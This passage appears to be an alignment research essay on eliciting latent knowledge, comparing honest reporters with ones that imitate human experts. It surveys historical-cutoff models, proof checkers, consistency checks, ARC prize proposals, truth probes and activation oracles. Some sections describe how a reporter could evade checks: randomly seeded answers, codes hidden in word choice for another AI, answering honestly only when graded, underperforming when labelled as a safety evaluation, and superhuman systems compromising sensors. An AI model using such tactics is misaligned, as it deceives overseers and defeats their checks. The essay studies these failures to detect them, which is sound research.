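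**(0.8 ÷ 0.5)¹⁶ × (0.2 ÷ 0.5)⁴ ≈ 47 to 1**

The researchers could see that the reporter disagreed with the experts before any of the trials finished. The results show that it had good reason to. If just ten of the trials had succeeded, the reporter might still have been honest, because the model itself might have been overconfident. Forecasts therefore measure truthfulness well, but measure honesty only when there is other evidence of what the model expected.

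*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), a benchmark from May, asks models about discoveries that scientists published after the models' training data ends. As the title indicates, models may forecast such discoveries poorly. An AI auditor looks for leaks by listing every paper, system or dataset that an answer names and checking whether any is too recent for the model to know. An answer that names nothing passes automatically, so this check would miss a model that had read about a discovery and described it in general terms. Newer models may do better, but as long as a model forecasts badly, its forecasts are weak evidence of whether it would report a good one.

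In an appendix, Cotra suggests using outcomes to measure how much a model could have told people. Researchers would train one copy of a stock-picking model on feedback from analysts with the best available tools and AI assistance, and another on what the stocks actually did over the following year. If the first copy did as well as the second, the analysts' feedback would probably have drawn out most of what the model could offer. The second copy resembles the ceiling in weak-to-strong experiments, except that its correct labels come from events no analyst could have known about.

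### Models that know only the past

Forecasting tests are slow because researchers have to wait for the events. They can avoid the wait by training a model only on text written before some date. The researchers then know about later discoveries that the people who wrote the training text did not. If such a model had worked out something nobody knew at the time, researchers could test whether it reported this or repeated the opinion of the time.

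*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. It mentions that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Part of the evidence was already in print by 1911, since astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts.

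So far there is little sign that these models have knowledge that people in their periods lacked. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. This pattern may not show how far ahead the model can predict. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tests a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 on histories that scholars compiled later. The model's surprise rises for later years, but so does that of other models trained on older text, including one whose training collection contained the test text. The paper therefore treats surprise as a measure of how much of a year's record was in the training data. A model could show little surprise at an event because its training data described that event or similar ones, even if it could not have predicted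 the event.

A more basic problem is that later information can leak into the training text. Talkie's training text was supposed to end in 1930, but the model can give some details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Modern editions of old books can contain new introductions and footnotes, and library records can give the wrong date. Software that transcribes old pages can also add modern facts if it uses a modern language model.

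*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests whether later text leaked into models' training data by asking them about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The researchers take correct recall of an event after a model's cutoff as evidence of leakage. This is sensible for an event like an assassination, which nobody could have inferred. But a model that had worked out a later discovery would look much the same as one that had read about it. To show that a historical model had made a discovery, researchers would need to find the earlier evidence it used and check that removing this evidence from training also removed the answer.

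Talkie's success at programming is probably the best hint that it has abilities beyond its period. Levine and colleagues showed it example programs in Python, a language created decades after Talkie's cutoff, and asked it to write new ones. In one case, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it correctly wrote one that shifted each letter back. All its correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. This shows that it can learn something new from a prompt, which is different from already knowing it.

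When asked about the future, talkie mostly gives the answers one would expect from 1930. The Decoder article *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026* describes it doubting that there would be a second world war and imagining a 2026 of steamships and railroads. It could be imitating the writers of its time or giving its own best guess. If it has no better guess than theirs, its answer would be the same either way. Larger models may be more useful here. In April, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect over a trillion words and word fragments of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

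### Proof checkers

In mathematics, AI models now reach truths that no human held. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer had checked the proof, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues write for the committee that the earlier human work behind the proof did not receive proper credit. The result solves half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. Also in November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

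These proofs show that a model trained largely on human text can establish an important result before any human does.

A proof checker confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, but it doesn't test whether the model reports honestly. A person can therefore accept a checked proof from a model they don't trust at all. The proof would be just as valid if the model had been trying to please its users or had no opinion about whether the theorem was true.

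Asking a model whether these theorems were true before anyone had proved them would not have been a good test either, because an expert simulator and a direct translator would probably both have answered yes. Most mathematicians already expected the Riemann hypothesis to hold, and physicists had relied on Yang–Mills theory for decades.

A better test would use statements that experts get wrong. In 1914, J. E. Littlewood proved that a standard formula for estimating how many primes there are below a given number sometimes gives an answer that is too low. The estimate had been slightly too high for every number anyone had checked, so it was natural to think it always would be. If a model had discovered Littlewood's result first, asking it whether the estimate was always too high would have separated the two reporters, and a proof could have graded the answer.

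People still have to trust models about some parts of a mathematical project, such as whether a formal statement means what they intended, which a proof checker cannot verify. A model might prove a theorem about a slightly different object and present it as the theorem people asked for. Experts can catch this by reading the definitions, but that will become harder as definitions get longer and less familiar. Models also advise people on which lemmas are likely to be true and which approaches are worth pursuing. Researchers could record this advice and grade it when proofs or counterexamples appear, which would test the models' reports as well as their ability to find proofs.

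### The truths that get checked

All four keys have a similar limit. They grade only those truths that someone can eventually check, and these may be unlike the rest.

| Key | Who knew the answer when the model gave it? | What it cannot grade |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The person who made the record | Facts that nobody recorded |
| Games | Possibly nobody | Questions without a score |
| Later events | Nobody | Outcomes that come too late or that people prevent |
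| Proof checkers | Possibly nobody | Claims that nobody can state formally |

The size of the problem depends on how many questions fall outside the keys. Let *c* be the share of questions that someone eventually checks, and *h* the share of those that a reporter answers honestly. Without further assumptions, its honesty across all questions lies between

**c × h** and **c × h + (1 − c)**

If people eventually check 30% of the questions and the reporter is honest on 95% of those, its overall honesty could be anywhere from 28.5% to 98.5%. The width of this range equals the share of questions left unchecked, here 70%. Checking more questions of the same kind makes the 95% figure more precise but barely narrows the range.

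Researchers could narrow it if they had reason to think that the checked questions were typical, but often they are not. Later events, for example, are least useful for grading warnings that people take seriously. Suppose a model warns regulators that two drugs together damage the kidneys. If regulators ban the combination, nobody learns whether the warning was right. If they ignore the warning, they eventually find out, but people will have been hurt if it was right.

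Measurements of outcomes can also become unreliable as models become more capable. In a footnote, Cotra writes that strongly superhuman systems could compromise the cameras and sensors used to measure outcomes, as in the SmartVault example. Cotra would find it frightening to have to train superhuman models entirely on medium- and long-term outcomes, but thinks these outcomes could be used to check whether other methods work.

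### A test with withheld discoveries

Supporters of transfer could reply that a test limited to checkable questions can still be fair. Researchers could choose discoveries made after the training text ended, develop a method without using the answers, and grade it once. A model trained on old text would suit this well if it were capable enough.

For example, researchers could train a model on text from before 1931 and run the test as follows:

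1. They draw 400 claims at random from scientific textbooks of 1930 and write down the opposite of each. Specialists decide which claims later evidence has overturned, and keep the results sealed.
2. A separate team trains a reporter using the textbooks' claims as labels, or no labels at all. It makes every choice, including which layer to read and which output means "true", without the sealed answers.
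3. The specialists use half of the sealed answers to train a probe on the same model, and test it on the other half. This estimates what the model knows beyond its period.
4. They grade the reporter once on that second half.

Researchers need to sample the claims before looking up the answers, because a sample of famous discoveries would be biased. They also need the probe because the model may know nothing beyond its period, in which case a bad score would not show dishonesty.

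Suppose the specialists find that 60 of the 400 claims are false, 30 of them in the second half. A reporter that repeats the textbooks would reject none of those 30. If the probe rejects 18 and the reporter being tested rejects 12, the reporter has recovered two-thirds of what the probe found. The researchers also have to check how many of the 170 sound claims in that half the reporter rejects, because one that rejected 40% of all claims at random would also reject about 12 of the false ones, along with about 68 of the sound ones.

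One claim might be that continents do not move. Alfred Wegener had argued in 1912 that they do, pointing to matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic, but many geologists in 1930 still disagreed. Wegener's argument would have been in the model's training data, so the researchers should score cases like this separately from those where nobody had yet proposed the right answer, because only the second kind involves knowledge no human held at the time.

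The test would be hard for ICM and similar methods, which search for labels that predict one another. Scientific opinion in 1930 was fairly coherent, so the search could easily settle on the answers in that era's textbooks, even where they were wrong. This is the failure researchers most need to know about, because with a current model the search could just as easily settle on today's scientific opinion.

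Ordinary graded tests cannot rule out a reporter that answers honestly whenever someone could grade the answer and imitates people otherwise. Models trained only on old text can help test for this. A model trained only on text up to 1930 would have no information about the later mapping of the ocean floor or satellite measurements of continental movement, so it might well treat whether continents move as a question nobody could settle. If it still answered honestly, this would be some evidence against a reporter that depends on whether the model predicts that people can check the answer.

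Researchers could start a simpler version now with the strongest current models. They would collect open mathematical conjectures, ask mathematicians whether they expect each one to be true, and record the answer given by a reporter for the model. The informative conjectures would be those on which the reporter's answer differs from the mathematicians' expectations. As AI systems settle these conjectures, proof checkers could grade the answers. The researchers would have to fix the reporter in advance and keep the surveyed opinions out of its training. They should also record how many conjectures remain unsettled, since the ones that AI can prove soonest may be those on which a model's knowledge is easiest to read.

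## Evidence that needs no answer key

People will have to act on the model's answers to some questions that still have no answer key. Researchers can't score a reporter on these questions, but they can check whether its answers contradict each other, see how the answers respond to changes inside the model, and examine the model's activations and weights. Any of these checks could, in principle, distinguish a direct translator from an expert simulator.

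### Contradictions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for mistakes in systems whose individual decisions no person can grade. Each of their checks pairs a relation *P* between questions, which people can verify, with a relation *Q* that the true answers must then satisfy. A model *f* passes if

**P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)**

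If it fails, at least one of its answers is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

Their main subject was Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. It should also stay the same after a player makes the only legal move. The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

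| Change to the position | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

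Large errors were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after its recommended move was played. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A method designed to find failures found up to nine times more large ones than random sampling did.

The same idea works for forecasts, which nobody can grade until the events happen. Here researchers often measure inconsistency as the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example in which a model estimated the chances that a stock's return would fall in one range (0.4000), in the range next to it (0.3833), and in the two ranges combined (0.8167). The first two should add up to the third. A bettor who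 buys a third of a unit on each separate range and sells a third of a unit on the combined range makes

**(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.011**

whatever the stock does, because the payouts cancel.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models this way. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for the most consistent model to 0.199 for the least. The models differed much less in accuracy, but the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model's forecasts about ten times less consistent.

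Simple consistency checks may no longer be hard for models. Most models tested in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two, one of which compares nested outcomes such as Bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 and above $220,000. Both checks compare outcomes of a single event, which may be easier than keeping answers to separate questions consistent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), from November, still describes inconsistency as typical of language-model forecasters and attributes it to people querying them separately about each event.

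### Why a consistent reporter may still be a simulator

Consistency is only a rough guide to accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared ten checks with forecasters' errors. Violations of a check on conditional probabilities correlated with error at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For a check on whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Some of the agreement arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

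Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks they had used to adjust it, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts did not reliably improve. However, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which training on the outcomes of past forecasts reduced contradictions, even though the training did not target them.

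A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still badly wrong. One that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is also coherent.

The main problem with using consistency to detect an expert simulator is that experts' beliefs can be consistent even when they are wrong. Clinicians who think two drugs are safe together will also think that patients taking both don't need extra kidney tests and that a warning label would be pointless. A reporter that imitates them can give all these answers without contradicting itself. Real people make incoherent probability judgments, so a very faithful imitation might fail some checks, but a reporter that imitates a careful expert would pass them. A direct translator, which reports the model's own beliefs, would fail whenever those beliefs conflicted.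 These checks therefore find errors, but either kind of reporter could have made them.

A better test for honesty would compare the reporter's answers with something the model does for another purpose. Suppose the model also predicts patients' laboratory results, and predicts declining kidney function for people who take both drugs. If the reporter says the combination is harmless, researchers can see the conflict without knowing whether the drugs do any damage. An expert simulator could avoid the conflict only by giving up the experts' answer. The test works only where the honest answer and the experts' answer lead to different predictions. It would fail in the SmartVault, where the predicted footage looks the same whether or not the thief has taken the diamond.

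### Making imitation costly

Researchers could also change training so that it no longer treats the two reporters equally. A *regularizer* is an extra term in the training objective that favors some solutions over others that fit the labels equally well. It can depend on what happens inside the model. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers only training that depends on behavior, so it does not apply to such a regularizer.

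In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for ways to train an honest reporter and received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups them by the counterexamples that defeat them. One group starts from a simple difference between the reporters. When the predicted footage looks the same whether the diamond is safe or stolen, only the direct translator's answers depend on the predictor's internal state. Training could therefore reward answers that vary with that state:

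**training loss = errors on labeled questions − λ × how much answers vary when the footage is the same**

where λ sets the size of the reward.

ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a *random seed*, an arbitrary number that determines the outcome of a random choice. Suppose the footage would leave a careful person 90% sure that the diamond is safe. The reporter calculates this probability, then uses the internal state to choose between "safe" and "stolen", choosing "stolen" about one time in ten. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but are unrelated to whether there was a thief. On training questions where people are certain, there is nothing to randomize, so it still matches every label. If imitating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's knowledge, imitating one with a random seed is probably simpler than translating it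 too.

This reporter can pass consistency checks by choosing an entire possible world and answering every question as if that world were real. Planted coin flips would catch it, because it could only guess on which nights the experimenter had swapped the diamond. The counterexample was enough for ARC to reject the proposal, but experimenters could still test whether ordinary training would produce such a reporter.

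Another group of proposals rewards answers that are useful as well as variable. A second AI tries to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter earns a reward if its answers help. Randomly seeded answers would help little, because an AI with limited computing power would find them hard to decode. But the reporter could hide a code for the second AI in its choice of words. If training allowed only short, fixed answers, the reporter could instead encode information in its answers to questions that people are unsure about, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Requiring consistent answers would make this harder, and the Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to proposals that only this more elaborate kind of code could defeat.

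A third approach penalizes sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a robber repeatedly tries to put a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt as on the one before. On the tenth attempt, the switch happens entirely between two frames. The human simulator's answer changes from "stolen" to "safe", although little has changed in the vault since the ninth attempt. But this approach can also penalize an honest reporter, because small changes inside the predictor may not correspond to small changes in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a small internal change that can reverse what a sentence says about the world, and an honest reporter then has to reverse its answer.

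### Burns's four hypotheses

Collin Burns, who developed contrast-consistent search (CCS), proposed looking directly for the model's belief among its internal features. The plan depends on four hypotheses about a language model that knows much more than people do:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find and list all of them.
3. One of them is what the model itself takes to be true.
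4. Researchers can tell which one it is without using labels.

Burns expected a feature for what people would say, for example, but doubted that a model would keep track of what Bill Gates in particular would say unless the prompt called for it. To build the list, researchers could find one feature with an unsupervised method, then search for others that also satisfy the consistency requirements but are not correlated with the first. If the list has *n* entries, picking out the model's belief takes

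**log₂ n bits of information**

Burns usually imagined needing one to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight features.

If there are only two features, one for human opinion and one for the model's belief, their confidence might show which is which. On questions that people can't answer, the human-opinion feature should be close to 50%, while the model's belief could be close to 0% or 100%. If, on a thousand such questions, one feature assigns an average probability of 55% to whichever answer it rates higher and the other assigns 95%, the second is more likely to be the model's belief.

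Researchers would have to choose questions on which people admit that they don't know. The clinicians are confident and wrong about the two drugs, so confidence would not reveal which feature represents the clinicians' view. A feature that represents an overconfident speaker would also look like the model's belief on this test.

A model might also represent what a deceptive AI would say. Burns's suggestion for this case assumes that a liar has to keep track of when it is lying. If so, activations involved in simulating the liar should better predict where its answers differ from the honest ones. This test requires already having access to both the feature for the honest answers and the feature for the liar's.

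### Evidence on the first three hypotheses

Recent evidence seems to complicate the first two hypotheses. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained a probe on many kinds of true and false statements, removed the direction it found from the activations, and repeated the process on what remained. The first five directions found this way were at right angles to each other, and each separated true from false well on every kind of statement. After removing four of these general directions, the paper found more directions that each worked on only one kind of statement.

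There are therefore more than a few truth-like directions. This doesn't refute Burns, because directions that always give the same answers would count as one feature, since nobody would need to choose between them. All five general directions matched the labels, so they could not differ much on labeled questions. They might differ on questions nobody can answer, and researchers could measure that without knowing which direction was right. But finding the directions required labels, so the experiment does not show that anyone could list them without an answer key.

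Causal tests in the same study raise a problem for the third hypothesis. Pushing the model's activations along a specific direction made it more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly less confident in them. A probe may therefore be able to read a feature that the model doesn't use.

Burns argued that a model would represent truth because this helps it predict what comes next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives this some support with a one-layer model trained on sequences of two claims, which either both followed a fixed rule or were both random. The model developed a truth direction that made it more confident about the second claim when the first was true. But "true" meant following the rule in the training text, so a model trained on human writing could learn accepted opinion in the same way. *Probing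 the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly warns that truth probes probably detect an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs.

The historical role-play experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues show some of this mixing. Ordinary role-play barely raised the truth scores of a character's false beliefs, but those beliefs still scored higher than false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. This was true for all 15 characters, with both prompts and ordinary fine-tuning.

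Truth directions also become less reliable when a model has to work something out. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes trained on simple facts about cities did much worse when a few reasoning steps were added. This is a concern because knowledge no human holds would often come from long inferences, but the largest model in the study had only 9 billion parameters.

### Models that read other models

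Instead of searching for one direction, researchers can train a model to read activations and describe what they contain. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. A question to the oracle contains placeholder symbols, and the researchers add activations from the original model, called the subject model, at those positions. If *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and *v* is the one it has to read, the new activation is

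**h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖**

which makes the added part as large as the oracle's own activation.

The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about instructions the subject model had received. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true, or predict the words before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on subject models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. The oracles had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. In one test, the subject model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, researchers fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. Oracles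 for the open models identified details such as the person's favorite food about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. The fine-tuned open models could answer open-ended questions about these facts more than 80% of the time, so their oracles missed most of what the models could report. Oracles also often guess when they have little information.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, made oracles less vague and less likely to invent details. The oracles' overall score on a new set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Asking the same question several times also helped. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but this left answers for only 19.4% of the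 cases.

Checking whether an oracle's answers agree with each other is useful because it needs no answer key, but an oracle that reliably repeats expert opinion would also give consistent answers. It is also hard to interpret an oracle's failure to mention a concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether an oracle can put it into words.

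### Whether the problem returns in a weaker form

An activation oracle is itself a reporter, and its developers trained and graded it on questions with known answers, so it could be an expert simulator. Oracle researchers already struggle with a version of this problem called *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the text the subject model was reading and answers from that text alone. Such an oracle, if asked whether the model represents the two drugs as harmful, might work out that the text was about those drugs and say what a clinician would say.

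To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues had another model split the subject model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half, but plausibly answerable from its activations. The second half serves as the answer key, so no person had to know the answer in advance.

The problem returns here in a weaker form, because people can often answer questions about a model by running it, and they can create as many of these questions as they like. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) plans to train an oversight model on many such experiments. One example program gives a model the same tasks with and without a label that identifies them as a safety evaluation, then measures how much worse the model does when the label is present. Running the program provides the correct answer even if nobody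 could have predicted it.

But running a model doesn't directly show what it believes. If a model writes that the drugs are safe, it may only be imitating clinicians, so an oracle that correctly predicts this sentence has learned what the model outputs but may not have learned what it believes. Steinhardt's working hypothesis is that researchers can express any well-defined question about a model as a program of this kind. For a question about belief, they would first have to decide which measurements count. For example, they might suppress a feature and check whether the model's predictions of kidney function change. The oracle could then learn to predict such results for new questions, though its answers would still depend on the researchers' definition of belief.

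### Reasoning from the model's structure

ARC is trying to avoid generalizing from examples altogether. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a program of *mechanistic estimation*, which means predicting how a network will behave from its weights instead of from a sample of its outputs. ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic", but its usual rule is never to assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. The rule applies to parts of the network as well as the whole. Expecting a method to work on ungraded questions because it worked on graded ones is the kind of assumption ARC wants to avoid.

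A single artificial neuron shows the idea. Suppose it computes

**max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂)**

where *x₁* and *x₂* are independent random inputs from a standard normal distribution. The sum inside the brackets then has a standard deviation of 5, so the neuron's average output is exactly 5 ÷ √(2π), or about 1.99. Someone who instead ran the neuron on 100 random inputs and took the average would typically be off by about 0.3.

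In a larger network, the neurons depend on one another and exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. A method from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) carries an approximate probability distribution through the network without running it on any particular input. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that this significantly outperforms random sampling for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are simple networks made of successive layers of neurons.

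The eventual aim is to estimate the risk of failures too rare to observe. With sampling alone, people would need about three million test cases without a failure to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million cases. Winer describes a pipeline in which researchers track structure as it appears during training, use it to improve their estimate of the risk of catastrophic failure, and train the model to lower that estimate.

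This is still a long way off. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no knowledge to elicit. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists trained networks among the open problems, along with very deep networks, narrow networks, and realistic inputs that researchers know only through examples. Handling trained networks will probably require information about how training shaped them. The Alignment Research Center's public contest to improve its algorithms also uses random networks.

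Even a perfect estimator would need a defined quantity to estimate. Winer's list of missing ingredients includes a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or their effects. To estimate how often a reporter contradicts what the model represents, researchers would need a formal definition of what the model represents, and finding one is much of the original problem.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, an optional ingredient on the same list, might avoid this by determining whether an output looks good for the right reasons. In the SmartVault, the predicted footage normally shows a diamond because a diamond is in front of the camera. If a plan led the predictor to produce the same footage through a different internal process, the detector could flag it, and people could reject the plan without knowing what had happened to the diamond. They would still need ordinary cases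 in which they trusted the reason for the footage, and the detector would have to work on trained networks.
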